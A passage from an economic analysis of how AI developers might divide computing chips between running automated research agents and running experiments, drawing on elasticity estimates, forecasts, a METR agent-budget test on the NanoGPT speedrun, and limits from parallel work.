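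| 0.5 | 2.1% | 38.9% | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 6% | 35% | 10 times |
| 2 | 26% | 15% | 43 times |
| 2.58 | 36% | 5% | 59 times |

If σ is below 1, the share of chips given to copies should fall as each copy needs less compute, because the freed chips are better used to test the copies' ideas than to run even more copies. If σ is above 1, the share should rise, leaving fewer chips for experiments. The number of copies grows whatever the value of σ.

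Experiments that need more chips have the same effect on the split as copies that need fewer. If useful experiments need ten times as many chips because the models have grown, the split changes just as it does in the table.

The split also implies how much research extra copies would add. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a developer minimises its costs, 1% more of an input raises research by 1% times that input's share of spending. At Dean's split, copies use 15% of the research chips, so 1% more copies would produce about 0.15% more research. If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of copies that needed no chips would raise research by only 37%, including the gain from moving the copies' chips to experiments.

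A developer does not need to find the best split exactly. This table shows how much research it would lose by dividing the 41% differently:

| Copies | Experiments | Research lost if σ is 1 | Research lost if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| 3% | 38% | 3% | 7% |
| 6% | 35% | none | none |
| 12% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| 20.5% | 20.5% | 24% | 33% |

Giving research agents half or twice the best number of chips reduces research output by less than a tenth. Larger errors reduce it a lot, especially if labour and experiments are complements.

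### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, labour and computing must be easy to substitute for each other. The estimate of σ is the percentage by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

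This method gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with a different measure of experiments, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. They divided a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, to estimate how many near-frontier experiments it could run. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments have to grow together.

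Companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, and the two versions lead to different explanations. One uses the price of computing, which fell. A company spends a larger share of its budget on something that has become cheaper only if it is using it to replace something else. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. In that case, the growing share implies that companies cannot easily do without these experiments.

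The data is too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who work on products and operations.

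Later evidence makes the one-third assumption look doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments. Experiments therefore used nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much. If the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, the error would not affect σ, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong.

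Both estimates are also for human researchers. An AI copy may be better or worse than a person at learning from a small experiment, so σ could be different for AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a test that gives teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, which they note would be cheaper with AI labour. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

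How many chips to give research agents depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. They did for Muon, a training method that first appeared in a public contest to train a very small model as fast as possible and that developers have since widely adopted. But one researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and think that more research could improve predictions from small experiments. Agents that made such predictions well would raise the value of extra labour.

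Dean's forecast implies a σ below 1. Copies get 6% of the chips throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%, even though copies come to take less compute to run and become far more able. The number of tokens produced per H100e rises about 1.5-fold during the year. If each token also became ten times as useful for research, the change in the split would imply a σ of about 0.66.

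### The case for running no copies

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a developer should run no automated researchers unless they have better ideas than its best people. It guesses that developers use about 60% of their chips to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Human researchers already have more ideas than they can test. If an automated researcher's ideas are only as good as theirs, testing one of them means leaving an equally good human idea untested, and running the automated researcher also uses chips.

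Hiring another person raises the same problem, because the new researcher's experiments take chips from colleagues. Inference Magazine suggests that laboratories may do better to concentrate their chips on a few exceptional researchers and have everyone else help them. It also acknowledges that research would speed up more if copies needed little compute to run.

As evidence that chips are the bottleneck, it quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who estimated that the company's Gemini programme might be five times faster with ten times more compute. Taken literally, this means that 1% more compute produces 0.7% more progress. If doubling both labour and compute would double progress, then 1% more labour would produce 0.3% more. It would then make sense to spend up to 30% of the research budget on labour, so the estimate does not justify running no copies at all.

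The argument also assumes that copies mainly supply ideas. But they can get more information out of the same chips by writing code, finding bugs, and watching experiments to stop the ones that are failing. Inference Magazine expects little gain from this, because it thinks writing code is a small part of a researcher's job.

The strongest reply is that an agent costs little compared with the experiments a researcher runs. Suppose a researcher can use 2,000 GPUs, which cost $35 million a year at $2 an hour each. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, would have cost about $400,000 a year if each wrote 70 tokens per second for a quarter of the time. That is just over 1% of the cost of the GPUs, excluding the cost of processing the text the copies read.

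Agents have become a larger expense since then. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, which is 2.5% of the cost of 2,000 GPUs. For the top tenth of researchers, whose agents used at least $23,000 a day, the figure is 24% or more, which is no longer negligible beside the cost of experiments.

A developer that already employs researchers can work out whether its first copy is worth running. People and copies now both supply labour, so the best number of copies can be zero. If σ is 1 and a copy does the same work as a person, the best split is:

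**Chips for copies per researcher = (1−α) × P − α × c**

P is the number of research chips per human researcher, and c is the number of chips one copy needs. A negative result means that the developer should run no copies. With α at 0.85, close to Dean's split:

| Research chips per person | Chips per copy | Best number of copies per person |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 | none |
| 2,000 | 110 | 2 |
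| 2,000 | 3.7 | 80 |

OpenAI's spending in October 2026 suggested that 110 H100e do the work of one person. At that rate, it isn't worth running any copies for a researcher with 200 chips, and it is worth running only two for a researcher with 2,000. The middle case for 2030 assumes that a copy needs 3.7 H100e, which makes a large automated workforce worthwhile. Whether Inference Magazine is right therefore depends on how many chips a copy needs and how good the copy's ideas are.

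Experiments become scarce again when there are millions of copies. If the developer in the middle case used 35% of its chips for experiments, or about 60 million H100e, each of its 2.7 million copies would have about 22. GPT-4's training took about 3 × 10^25 operations, by the estimate behind Davidson's 2023 calculation. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 22 H100s would take more than a century to do that many. Most copies would have to work on small experiments or share large ones.

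If the developer took chips from experiments to raise the share for copies to 20%, it would have about 9.2 million copies with fewer than four H100e each. It would then have to judge whether the extra copies could improve the remaining experiments enough to make up for losing 40% of them.

### How agents spent a research budget

In July 2026, METR published a test of how much agents can achieve when they have to pay for both their tokens and their experiments. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100s. Contestants in the speedrun, which also produced Muon, have cut the record from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024.

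METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants reported spending an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR combined their answers with an AI model's estimates and settled on 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% increase in training speed.

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100s. METR compared them using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are more cost-effective than people only below that budget.

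The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that around 70% of their ideas would be worth adopting but found most of them unoriginal.

The exact horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a person needs $1,000 to achieve a 1% improvement, and rises to $14,400 if a person needs $10,000. METR's estimate of the human cost may be too low because it leaves out some of the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas.

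Experiments made up about 70–90% of the agents' spending in most runs. If half the price of the models' tokens is profit, running the agents accounted for between 5% and 18% of the cost excluding that profit. Dean's split, in which copies use 15% of the research chips, falls within that range.

People divided their budgets very differently. The two contestants set 25 records between them, and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total on computing. That is about $280 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 for 24 hours of work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. One contestant said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

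Labour therefore fell from more than 90% of the cost to less than a third when agents did the work. If σ is below 1, cheaper labour should cause this shift, because the savings are worth more when spent on experiments. But METR thinks the agents probably wasted many experiments, because its setup gave them 32 H100s whether they needed them or not. It expects a better setup to lower the cost without greatly increasing the improvements the agents find. The agents may also have needed more experiments because their ideas were worse.

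NanoGPT is an easy case for agents in that each training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that testing some methods for frontier models can cost millions of dollars in compute. Copies working on such methods would need far more experiment compute than the NanoGPT agents did.

### Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work

Extra copies of an agent often repeat each other's work, but the formula for the best split counts ten copies as ten times the labour of one. METR's agents could find only certain kinds of improvement, such as better settings for the training program. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings. Once one run has produced the improvements an agent can find, a second run adds little.

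Economists represent this duplication with a number λ between 0 and 1. Progress rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power λ, so a thousand times as much effort gives:

| λ | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies λ to the whole research effort, so duplication makes research less valuable compared with training but doesn't change how chips are split between copies and experiments. If only the copies duplicate each other's work, the copies should get fewer chips. With σ at 1 and λ at 0.5, their best share falls from 6% of the developer's chips to about 3%.

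In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is always a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Some experiments have to wait for earlier results, and a large workforce has to divide up the work, share what it learns and combine its findings.

Unlike people, copies of an AI model can start with identical knowledge and read one another's code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large, one-time increase in the number that can work together. But the copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who disagreed, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

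Nobody knows how high the limit is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this test, we can't know whether 2.7 million copies would be far too many or well within the limit.

Tasks that agents cannot do impose another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research needs many different tasks and that none can fully replace another. Its baseline for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. If agents can do 80% of the tasks and people have to do the rest, its formula gives:

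| Copies per human researcher | Research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 times |
| 100 | 32 times |
| 1,000 | 52 times |
| Unlimited | 62 times |

The first ten copies multiply research by ten, because people can concentrate on the tasks only they can do. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 raises research by only 60%. The model leaves out experiments, so the real gains would be smaller.

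Some AI researchers also expect large but limited gains. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each person at their company had 30 copies working 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very uncertain. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

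They disagreed about how much the experiments themselves could improve. Some expected large gains if every experiment were free of subtle mistakes and as informative as today's best. Others thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Small experiments would gain the most, because writing the code is often the largest part of their cost.

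The scenario gave the copies their own additional chips, so the researchers did not have to say how many chips they would take from experiments to run the copies. But their answers imply how strongly progress responds to labour. If 900 times as much labour doubles the rate of progress, 1% more labour raises the rate by about 0.10%. If the same increase in labour makes progress 20 times faster, 1% more labour raises the rate by 0.44%.

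By the rule that spending shares should match these percentages, the available evidence suggests the following shares for copies. The last column assumes that copies and experiments together use 41% of the developer's chips, as in Dean's forecast:

| Evidence | Share of research chips | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast for late 2027 | 15% | 6% |
| Agents' spending in the NanoGPT test | 5–18% | 2–7% |
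| Douglas' estimate for Gemini | up to 30% | up to 12% |
| Interviews about 900 times as much labour | 10–44% | 4–18% |

None of these four figures measures the best share directly. The first is a guess, the second comes from agents that may have wasted experiments, and the last two rest on a few opinions. If σ is well above 1, the best share could rise above this range as running each copy takes less compute. Still, 6% is a reasonable middle estimate, and 20% is near the top of what the evidence supports.

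### What developers do now

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Dean had expected users to take only 30% in 2025. If they continue to take half, copies and experiments together may get less than 41%, and the best share for copies will be smaller too.

No developer has published the share of its compute that its research agents use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running research agents, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, those agents must have used less than 1% of OpenAI's research compute at the start of the year.

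Spending by OpenAI's researchers gives a rough idea of the current level. The published figures for October imply an average of between $3,260 and $11,000 a day per researcher. If half of that is profit, each researcher's agents use 34 to 115 H100s. Every thousand researchers would therefore use between 0.5% and 1.6% of the 7 million H100e that OpenAI may have at the end of 2026. OpenAI has not said how many researchers it has, but 3,000 would use between 1.5% and 5%, which is consistent with the 4% that Dean forecast for 2026.

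Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. These figures would show how valuable developers think extra copies of an agent are, although a company that has just started using agents may not have found the best split yet.

### Taking chips from training or from customers

In Dean's forecast, the chips for extra research come from both training runs and customers:

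| Use | 2026 | Late 2027 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 6% | 35% | +29 |
| Running copies | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | −20 |
| Serving customers | 28% | 13% | −15 |

Of the 35 percentage points reallocated, only 2 go to running the copies, while 29 go to testing their ideas. If this is right, an automated workforce would take chips from training mainly to run experiments.

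The same rule of equal returns determines how much training a developer should give up. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a 1% gain in either is worth the same. In their calculation, efficiency triples every year, which is a growth rate of 1.1 in natural logarithms. If progress rises in proportion to the chips used for research, the best split is:

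**Research chips ÷ training chips = 1.1 × years of research before the training run**

A developer planning one year ahead should use about as many chips for research as for training, and one planning two years ahead should use 2.2 times as many. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, copies and experiments have about twice as many chips as training runs. If duplication reduces λ to 0.5, the ratios halve.

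This calculation may undervalue training. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that some better algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. A developer that took too many chips from training would then also lose part of the benefit of its research.

Moving chips from customers to research agents reduces revenue. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity, so it probably could have sold much of the computing its agents used. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year. If half the price customers pay is profit, a chip fully used by customers brings in about $35,000 a year. Moving 1% of a stock of 7 million H100e would therefore reduce sales by about $2.5 billion a year.

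That revenue could pay for twice as many chips as the developer moved. A developer that can wait for new chips may get more research in the long run by serving customers first. One researcher in Forethought's interviews thought companies would use some of their agents to earn money for this reason. A developer has more reason to accept the lost sales if new chips take years to arrive, or if it expects early research gains to speed up everything that follows. It could also first move the chips that serve free users, which bring in much less money.
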